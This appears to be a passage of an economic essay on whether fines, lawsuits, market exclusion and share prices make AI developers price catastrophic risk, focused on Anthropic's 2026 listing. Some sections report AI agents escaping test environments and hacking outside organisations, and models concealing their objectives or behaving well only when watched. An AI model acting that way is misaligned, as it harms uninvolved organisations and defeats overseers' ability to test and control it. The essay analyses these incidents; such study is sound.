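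The race example roughly shows how large the losses must be to deter haste. Haste brings a gain of 17.5 on 49, or about 36%, which is $536 billion for a developer worth $1.5 trillion. If haste raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 52%, the gain is 0.4, or about $12 billion. Even then, penalties that average less than $12 billion would not deter haste.

### When preventing small failures also prevents large ones

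Suppose the $1.5 trillion developer has a 20% chance each year of a failure that would cost it a tenth of its value, or $150 billion. It can buy any of three safeguards for $5 billion each. The value of a safeguard to shareholders is:

cut in the chance of the failure × $150 billion + cut in the chance of extinction × $1.5 trillion

| Safeguard | Cut in the chance of the failure | Cut in the chance of extinction | Value to shareholders |
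|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger containment of AI agents during tests | 10 points | 0.1 points | $16.5 billion |
| Filters that block embarrassing answers | 10 points | None | $15 billion |
| Research on models that hide their aims | None | 0.1 points | $1.5 billion |

Containment keeps AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, inside the computers where a company tests them. Shareholders would pay for containment because it prevents ordinary failures, and it would also protect against extinction at no extra cost. The research would save as many lives as containment, 8 million on average, but shareholders would not fund it because it would cost $5 billion and be worth only $1.5 billion to them. They would buy the filters, even though the filters would save no one from extinction.

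A priceable loss can therefore stand in for a catastrophe only if the two share causes. Investors must also learn of the failures and know which company to blame. Their expected yearly loss is:

number of failures × fraction that become public × fraction traced to the company × cost of each

If a company has ten failures a year, half become public, 40% of those are traced back to it, and each traced failure costs it $1 billion, its expected annual loss is $2 billion. Halving the number of failures would save shareholders $1 billion, but so would halving the fraction that become public, which may be cheaper. Frequency also matters, because investors can estimate the odds of frequent events, such as bankruptcies.

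### Fines worth days or minutes of revenue

The European Union's AI Act allows the largest fines. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds include breaking the Act intentionally or negligently, giving misleading information and refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model.

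Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, counting shares not yet outstanding, according to The Tech Portal. At that pace, its revenue for the year would be $44.3 billion, and the maximum fine would be $1.33 billion. A fine imposed during 2026 would be far smaller because it would be based on 2025 revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion.

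American state penalties are even smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives injured people no right to sue under it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

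| Highest penalty | Amount | Part of a $1.5 trillion value | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.00007% | 12 minutes |
| New York, per later violation | $3 million | 0.0002% | 36 minutes |
| EU, on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 0.009% | 27 hours |
| EU, on 2026 revenue at the nine-month pace | $1.33 billion | 0.09% | 11 days |

State penalties could add up if a company broke the law many times, but it would take more than a thousand Californian violations to match the top EU fine. Legislators had considered larger penalties, and New York first set its own at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier Californian bill would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's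 SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

The state laws mostly punish failures to disclose. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own safety framework. California's list is much the same. The last item is the most useful here because it penalizes companies for breaking promises they made voluntarily. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can reduce its exposure by promising less.

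Enforcement has only just begun in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* recounts that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and that its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin relied on the Euronews report and had not verified it independently.

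A fine is still some way off, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Constantin reports that lawyers also told the press that the Act exempts research and so does not cover models in testing. If they are right, EU fines would not apply to the failures that reveal most about whether a developer can control its systems. Political pressure may also deter the Commission. After the EU fined Google almost $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs, according to the report *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026).

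Even a top EU fine, if it were certain, would be about a ninth of the $12 billion gain from haste in the gentle race. A fine can still influence decisions where little money is at stake, such as whether to answer a regulator's letter, but it is too small to change when a company trains its next model.

### Taking a model off the market

Regulators can do more damage by stopping sales than by imposing fines. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from the EU, a 55-day exclusion would make it lose as much in revenue as it would pay for the top fine, and a year-long exclusion would cost it $8.9 billion. If investors expected the exclusion to be permanent, and a fifth of Anthropic's value depended on European customers, they would value the company $300 billion lower.

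Most of the lost revenue would also be lost profit, because Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that customers mostly pay for what they use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar actions could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

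This power is a better proxy for catastrophe than a fine because regulators can use it before anyone is hurt. The Commission may demand precautions when its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Providers of the most advanced models must address dangers that include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If investors expected a developer to fail such an evaluation, it would be worth less today, even if it had never had an accident.

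The Commission's power is weakest if the company refuses, because Article 101 punishes a provider that ignores its request with the same 3% fine, which might cost less than withdrawing a profitable model. A company that defied the Commission could expect further fines and would probably lose cautious business customers, so few would try it. Still, investors have to judge how likely the Commission is to use a power that would upset millions of users and the American government. At a 1% chance of permanent exclusion from the EU, the expected loss would be $3 billion, more than twice the top fine but only a quarter of the gain from haste in the gentle race.

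### Lawsuits over books, deaths and catastrophe

The largest payment so far settled a copyright case and had nothing to do with dangerous AI. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, and the case might have covered as many as 7 million books. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*, so Anthropic could in theory have owed about $1 trillion. Investors had recently valued the company at $183 billion. Anthropic said it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 each for some 500,000 books, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports.

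A court approved Anthropic's book settlement in July 2026. The company had paid $300 million during 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Claims by music publishers and others are still at an early stage.

The case shows that AI companies can face very large claims and may settle them for a small fraction of the amount. The settlement was 0.15% of the theoretical maximum, about 0.8% of the company's value at the time, and about 0.1% of $1.5 trillion. It is nearly useless as a proxy for catastrophe because the causes differ. A developer can avoid such claims by buying the books it trains on, but that doesn't make its model any safer.

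Lawsuits over deaths are closer to the dangers people fear. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven suits in California accusing OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and other wrongs after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicides or delusions. They argued that the company had released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In February 2026, another wrongful-death case joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, Tech Justice Law reports.

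That same month, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits for victims in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that in September, people present at the shooting, including students, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs accused executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety.

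It is too early to say what such claims are worth. Edelson wrote in May that courts were still working through the basic legal questions. One is whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product or as speech. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman told Michigan Public (2026) that he rejects treating chatbots as defective products and sees the issue as one of free speech. But the only court to consider whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output declined to extend that protection, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Rather than wait for an answer, the start-up Character.AI and its partner Google settled a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide and similar suits in three other states, as Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports.

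Social media penalties are a rough benchmark. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a child-safety case (University of Auckland, *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?*, 2026). It would take forty penalties of that size to cost shareholders 1% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion.

These suits meet some of the conditions. The deaths are visible, the plaintiffs name a particular company, and saved conversations may help them prove what a chatbot told its user. Some of the alleged causes could also contribute to much larger disasters. According to National Law Review, plaintiffs blame rushed testing and what they call a "sycophantic design", meaning a system optimised to please and validate its users. If a system has learned to please people when it was supposed to help them, the problem might get worse as systems become more capable.

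But a company can settle or prevent such cases without solving that problem. The plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits asked for chatbots to end conversations about self-harm and alert a user's emergency contacts. Those changes might save lives, but they wouldn't make it harder for a terrorist to get help with a biological weapon or for an AI system to escape its developer's control.

American states are asking for more than money. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and alleged help to school shooters. Its attorney general also wants Altman held personally liable, which would make the decision-maker liable, as Glynn proposed. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI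 division*. Eight other states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

In November 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed the lawsuit that comes closest to addressing extinction risk. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the companies knowingly built technology that they cannot reliably control and that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups rely on California's unfair competition law, claim that they had to divert money from other work to address the harm, and ask the judge to stop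 the companies from developing or deploying new models. No court had ruled on these claims when the groups sued.

If a permanent halt would cut a developer's value in half, even a 1% chance of such an order would mean an expected loss of $7.5 billion for the $1.5 trillion company, more than five times the top EU fine. The plaintiffs also cite the danger of catastrophe directly, so investors would not have to use smaller failures as a proxy for it.

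Pricing the lawsuit would still do little to reward careful companies. The plaintiffs want to halt all five developers, and if investors expect the court to treat them alike, they will lower each share price by the same percentage. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would get nothing back unless the judge was likely to exempt it. An order requiring each company to prove that its models are safe, like the one the eight states seek against OpenAI, would give shareholders a better reason to pay for safety.

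### A loss for refusing to do something

Anthropic's most prominent political loss came from refusing to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Nolan. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. In September, a divided appeals panel let the designation stand. Anthropic wants the full court to reconsider.

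The cost could extend well beyond government contracts. Anthropic warned investors that, whatever the courts decide, it might lose material revenue, and customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Investors can price all of this, but the resulting deduction discourages caution. Suppose the dispute lowers Anthropic's expected value by 1%, or $15 billion. Shareholders who care only about money would want the company to drop its restrictions if doing so recovered the $15 billion and the resulting loss of trust cost less. It is debatable whether the restrictions make a catastrophe less likely, and the government evidently disagrees with Anthropic about which uses are acceptable. The loss depends on what a powerful customer wants, so it isn't a general measure of danger.

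### Break-ins and delays

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Of the small failures in this section, these most resemble an AI catastrophe, because a system left the environment its developer meant to keep it in and acted against people who had not agreed to take part. A more capable system that did the same could cause far more harm, and containment that would have stopped these break-ins might also stop some larger ones.

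The incidents also became public, as did the names of the companies responsible. But those companies have not faced a large bill. The direct harm fell on the organisations that the agents entered, and the developers' own losses come mostly from investigations, extra security and delay. In its requests for information, the EU asks, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Building such environments costs money and may slow down testing.

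Delay is probably the largest of these costs. After Florida's September filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. At the discount rate of 0.25% a month in Gan's model of the race, a pause that delays all the profits of a $1.5 trillion company by one month costs shareholders $3.75 billion, assuming no rival takes its customers. If the pause also lowers the company's chance of winning the two-company race from 50% to 48%, they lose another $60 billion.

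A company can avoid a loss of that size by choosing not to pause, which makes the loss a weaker deterrent than the counterargument needs. A rival that suffered the same break-in but carried on training would avoid the loss and gain ground. Investors who see this may want better containment, so that no pause is necessary, or managers who won't stop. The cost of delay penalizes danger only when a regulator, a court or customers can impose it on companies that would rather continue. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, as one would expect given the race.

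### How far the CrowdStrike comparison goes

Mark Malek, the investment officer who compared the risk to CrowdStrike's failed update, told Axios that such an operational failure was "the more realistic template" for how an AI problem would hurt a portfolio. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% on the day of the failure in July 2024. An 11% fall from $1.5 trillion would be $165 billion, or about 124 times the top EU fine.

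On these numbers, shareholders have much more to fear from customers than from regulators. If haste made such a loss 10 percentage points more likely, it would cost shareholders $16.5 billion on average. That exceeds the $12 billion gain in the gentle race, but it is only about 3% of the gain when the winner takes nearly everything. Malek's template therefore supports the counterargument where rivals are close substitutes and customers can leave easily, but not in the steeper race, where the temptation to take risks is greatest.

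A one-day fall also overstates the lasting damage if investors later decide they overreacted. Shareholders who hold through a recovery may lose little. The fall matters more to a company about to sell shares, or to managers whose pay depends on the price that month.

CrowdStrike's failure met most of the conditions unusually well. Customers' computers stopped working, it was clear which company was to blame, and better testing of updates could have prevented the damage. An AI developer has similar reasons to test whether a new model deletes customers' files or leaks their data. Such tests would also catch some dangerous behaviour that nobody was looking for. They are less likely to reveal that a model will help someone make a weapon, because a customer who asks for that help has no reason to complain when the model gives it.

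### Failures that investors never see

Outsiders often depend on AI companies to tell them what went wrong. Anthropic disclosed that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, and that the group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since the disclosure might have driven customers away. A company that cared more about its share price could have looked less hard for such abuse.

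California's reporting law will help regulators more than investors. From 2027, a state office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the information will be anonymous and combined across companies, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Investors could therefore learn how many incidents occurred without learning which developers had them. Legislators also limited some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause harm, and kept companies' assessments of models for internal use out of public view, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This secrecy prevents investors from pricing a careful company differently from a lucky one, though it can encourage honest reporting, and publishing details of a security hole may help attackers.

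Near misses are the most valuable warnings and the easiest to hide. If an agent escapes its test environment and an engineer shuts it down before it reaches anyone else's computer, there may be no victim, lawsuit or news coverage. Punitive damages after near misses would put a price on them, but only if someone outside the company learned of them.

AI systems may also hide their own failures. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". A year with few reported failures would then be weaker evidence of safety than investors might hope.

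Suppose an investor thinks a developer is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe developer has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a visible failure. If a dangerous one has only a 50% chance, a clean year should lower her estimate of the chance that the developer is dangerous from 50% to about 36%. But if the dangerous developer's models behave well whenever anyone is watching, its chance of a clean year may also be 90%, and her estimate should stay at 50%. The share price would not fall until the models stopped behaving well, and by then it might be too late for the fall to change anything.

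Fast progress creates the same difficulty even if no model hides anything. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Small failures help only if there is time to learn from them. A company that has ten harmless break-ins over five years can improve its containment after each one. But if its systems become ten times more capable in a few months, the next break-in may be unlike any it has seen before.

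### When danger is good for sales

All these channels depend on a failure making the company poorer. But Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested to Axios that fear of powerful models may also increase spending on AI defences. A hospital that fears attacks by AI agents may buy AI to defend itself, possibly from the developer of those same agents.

Suppose two developers each have half of a market worth $100 billion a year. One causes an incident, and its share drops to 45%. If frightened customers also increase total spending by 20%, its revenue rises from $50 billion to $54 billion. Any market growth above about 11% would leave it better off. Its rival would gain more, with revenue of $66 billion, so the incident might still hurt the developer that caused it if the two are racing to build the next system. But investors who own both would see their combined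 revenue rise by a fifth, and would have no financial reason to want the incident prevented unless it harmed their other investments.

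## How did investors respond when a prospectus named existential risk?

An Anthropic researcher resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", weeks before anyone except the company's advisers and regulators had read its prospectus. A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

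Axios asked several people in finance that week whether investors cared. Naveen Sarma gave the bluntest answer, "No." Mandeep Singh thought fear of AI would increase spending on it, and added that a company promoting a share sale wants this kind of attention. Mark Malek worried more about operational failures, but still found it telling that Anthropic's own founder, Dario Amodei, had put a number on the danger. Nolan reports that Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

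The investor Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map" and that some feared talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company. Investors can price that loss, unlike extinction. If the company gave the government new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged total, a share worth $83 would fall to $74.70.

Semafor responded to the warnings with a mock list of risk factors, in which the company's lawyers regret using the word "terminal" near a valuation. Terminal value is the part of a share's price that comes from profits beyond the years an analyst forecasts one by one, and extinction risk does affect it more than the rest. The earlier examples put extinction in a single year. If the same risk returns every year, the price is roughly:

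price = next year's payoff / (required return − growth + yearly risk of extinction)

Suppose a developer's share will pay $4 next year, the payoff grows 6% a year, and investors require a return of 10%. The share is worth $100 with no extinction risk and about $80 with a risk of 1% a year. Under the same risk, a grocer's share that will pay $7, grows 2% a year and from which investors require 9% falls from $100 to about $88. The developer's share loses more because more of its profits lie far in the future, and this is true whoever causes the extinction. Anthropic is an extreme case. In late November its shares were priced at about 43 times its yearly revenue, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

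### Extinction as a business risk

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters obtained a copy and described it on 28 September, and the public version followed on 26 October. Risk factors appeared on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

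A long list of risks is, on its own, weak evidence of danger. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a prospectus omits, so a company has reason to include even risks it thinks are remote. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is better evidence of what Anthropic's management believes than the sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

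Risk factors describe what could hurt an investment, so Anthropic mostly tied each danger to a loss that the company would still exist to bear. According to NDTV Profit, it told investors that its brand, finances and results may suffer if it mismanages safety. Victims may sue if its models cause harm, and Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

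One of these losses doesn't depend on Anthropic's conduct. The company warned that a serious incident involving any developer's advanced AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business too. Suppose investors expect a rival's accident to cost Anthropic a tenth of its $1.5 trillion value, and put the odds at 5%. They will deduct $7.5 billion, which Anthropic can recover only if its rivals become safer. This gives its shareholders a financial reason to support rules for the whole industry.

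The prospectus gave little help to investors who wanted to pay more for a safer developer. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not state what it spends. The company had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. It also admitted that its models may notice when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Investors can't tell from these disclosures how much the company's safety spending improves safety.

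Thezvi complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability might outpace safety.

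Anthropic thus described to investors most of the conditions of the two-company race: a large reward for keeping up, a danger that everyone shares, and a penalty for being the only careful company. An investor who cared only about money could read all 93 pages and conclude that Anthropic should go faster.

### Who can slow the company down

A buyer who wanted Anthropic to go faster would have had trouble forcing it to, because the founders kept control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. It also has five classes of shares.

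| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Part of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly industrial partners such as Google and Amazon | Normally none | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
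| E | Employees | Special matters only | No |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their single share, and issuing more Class A shares does not dilute its 50.1%. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee.

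Anthropic told investors that this arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Under it, shareholders can't outvote the founders, whether they want a more reckless company or a more careful one.

The founders' finances could make caution either easier or harder for them to choose. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, worth about $141 billion at the offer price. That is roughly 9% of the company, so other people would bear about 91% of the financial cost if the founders chose caution. But each founder also has about $20 billion in one company and would gain a great deal from a plan that raised its value. The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. This weakens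 the personal motive but doesn't remove it, because a higher share price also means more money for the causes they support.

Outside investors can still refuse to buy shares. That threat was weak in the short run because Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold shares to the public. The threat is stronger over several years because Anthropic has computing commitments that thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion, and it will need investors again if revenue grows too slowly to cover them.

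The founders' control might also lower the share price for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they see a 10% chance that the founders will one day sacrifice half of the company's value for safety, they will deduct 5%, and a share that would otherwise sell for $87.37 will sell for $83. Even if somebody could detect that discount, it might reflect a fear that Anthropic will be too careful.

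### An investment like a donation

Anthropic's founders asked prospective shareholders not to regard buying the shares as a simple investment, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. OpenAI had gone further years earlier, warning investors in its for-profit arm that they could lose everything and would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

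OpenAI's warning describes a future in which investors are alive and perhaps very rich, unlike a warning of extinction. Under the formula for state prices with γ at 2, a person who consumes ten times as much as today values an extra dollar at a hundredth of what it is worth to them now. If such a future has a probability of 10% and a share would pay $1,000 in it, the payoff adds 95 cents to today's price, compared with $95 if consumption were the same as today. Abundance can make AI profits nearly worthless to the people who own them, but those profits become more valuable to investors whom AI leaves poorer, as in Chen's model.

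Investors kept giving OpenAI money on a scale that few donors would match. By December 2026, it was seeking $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, down from a target of $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). The report attributed the lower target to worries about OpenAI's valuation and its ability to raise cash. The precedent suggests that investors will accept very strange warnings from a company they expect to grow, but it doesn't show whether they believed this one and paid less because of it.

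### The sale and the first two weeks

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million at $83, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The National reported that orders reached about six times the number of shares available. The sale raised $81.34 billion, including $1.96 billion for existing shareholders who sold some of their stock, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Industrial partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price. The banks later exercised an option to buy more shares, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026).

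| Date in 2026 | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
| Lowest trade by 1 December | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 1 December, close | $110.76 |

Anthropic's shares closed on 1 December about a third above their offer price, based on the closing price given in *Anthropic Aktie vor dem Debüthoch* (2026). They had risen on their first day even though the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.25%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reports that the economist Mohamed El-Erian suggested investors were selling other stocks to make room for Anthropic.

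In September, Reuters reported an expected valuation of about $2 trillion, but the offer price implied only about $1.5 trillion. The 25% shortfall happens to match the top of Amodei's range for the chance of destruction, but it is a poor measure of fear. The same Reuters report described the warning about existential risk, so the warning was already there when the expected valuation was $2 trillion.

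AI shares also swung sharply between September and November as investors questioned whether heavy spending on the technology would pay off, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a spying scandal, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Thezvi reports that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% on its third-quarter revenue. He thinks the fall was small because traders already knew about its difficulties.

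### What analysts thought the shares were worth

Before the listing, PitchBook valued the shares at $79 and Morningstar at $92. Most analysts were more optimistic after it. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German summary, lists 14 price targets, which are analysts' forecasts of a share's price, usually about a year ahead. They range from $90 at HSBC to $300 at Arete Research, with a median of $127.50. Twelve analysts recommended buying and two recommended holding. MarketWatch found no analyst in FactSet's data who recommended selling.

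Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" and gave commercial reasons for his price target of $125. About 11,900 customers each spent more than $100,000 in a year and together supplied about 74% of revenue. Each dollar spent on computing produced $1.72 of revenue in the third quarter, up from 9 cents in 2023. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes had taken a similar approach in June in *Anthropic* (2026), which set out what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion.

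If Oliver had deducted Amodei's full estimate of 10% to 25% from his $125 target, the result would have been between $93.75 and $112.50, still within the range of his colleagues' targets. Analysts disagree so much about Anthropic's profits that comparing their targets wouldn't reveal even a 25% deduction for extinction.

Price targets are also a poor place to look for such a deduction. A target forecasts a share's price on a future date, which makes sense only if people are still trading shares then. An analyst who ignores extinction will never have to explain that error to a client, just as Metaculus forecasters are never penalized for wrongly predicting survival. But if a survivable disaster halved Anthropic's share price, analysts would have to explain why their targets had left it out.

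### Four explanations for the same price

The successful sale shows that some investors will finance a company that names existential risk in its prospectus. At least four explanations are possible. Investors may leave extinction out of the price, or they may include it but think it very unlikely. They may think it likely and still pay $83 because they expect enormous profits. Or they may have lowered their valuations to account for it long before the prospectus appeared, since Anthropic's leaders had talked about the danger for years.

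| What investors do | Value if extinction were impossible | Deduction | Price they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore extinction | $83.00 | None | $83 |
| Put its probability at 0.1% | $83.08 | $0.08 | $83 |
| Put it at 20% but expect very high profits | $103.75 | $20.75 | $83 |
| Put it at 10% and deducted it before October | $92.22 | $9.22 | $83 |

Only the last column is visible. The deductions also cancel when an investor compares Anthropic with another asset that extinction would make worthless. When thezvi compares Anthropic's stock with its bonds, he notes in passing that the company "might also kill everyone", in which case the two "perform identically".

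To separate the four explanations, we would need to know what investors would have paid for the same company without the danger, and no such company exists. SpaceX went public five months earlier with a much shorter list of risks, but it also launches rockets, earns its money differently and develops advanced AI of its own. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Anthropic's earlier valuation is also a poor comparison. It rose from $965 billion in the last private funding round to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price while public warnings became louder, but quarterly revenue had also grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

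We also cannot measure how the share price reacted to the warning on 26 October, because the shares were not yet trading. Even if they had been, an unchanged price would have been hard to interpret, because investors had read about the draft a month earlier.

The interviews with Sarma and Malek support the first explanation slightly more than the others, but thousands of buyers set the price, and different explanations may be true of different buyers. Some may also have bought because they thought Anthropic would handle the danger better than its rivals, and their orders would look the same as those of people who never thought about the danger.

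### A delay for safety, and a rising share price

Anthropic's shares were already trading on 30 November, so investors could react when Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, over safety concerns. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which went further than thezvi had expected from the prospectus.

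Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $260 billion to its fully diluted value, whereas the race models imply that a delay should make a company less valuable. The rise might suggest that investors reward caution.

But other news could explain the rise. AI shares were recovering, and investors expected an important group of stock indexes to add Anthropic, which would require funds that track them to buy its shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists both as positive news and the delay as neutral. According to MarketWatch, investors were also waiting for a cybersecurity announcement. Amodei's essay also contained proposals for regulation as well as the delay.

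The delay's expected cost is small compared with the $14.57 rise in the share price. At the discount rate in Gan's model, delaying all profits by six weeks would take about 34 cents off a $91.88 share. If the delay also cut the company's chance of winning a two-company race from 50% to 48%, it would take off another $3.68. The delay might have cost shareholders $4 a share while other news added more than $18, or it might have reassured customers and cost nothing.

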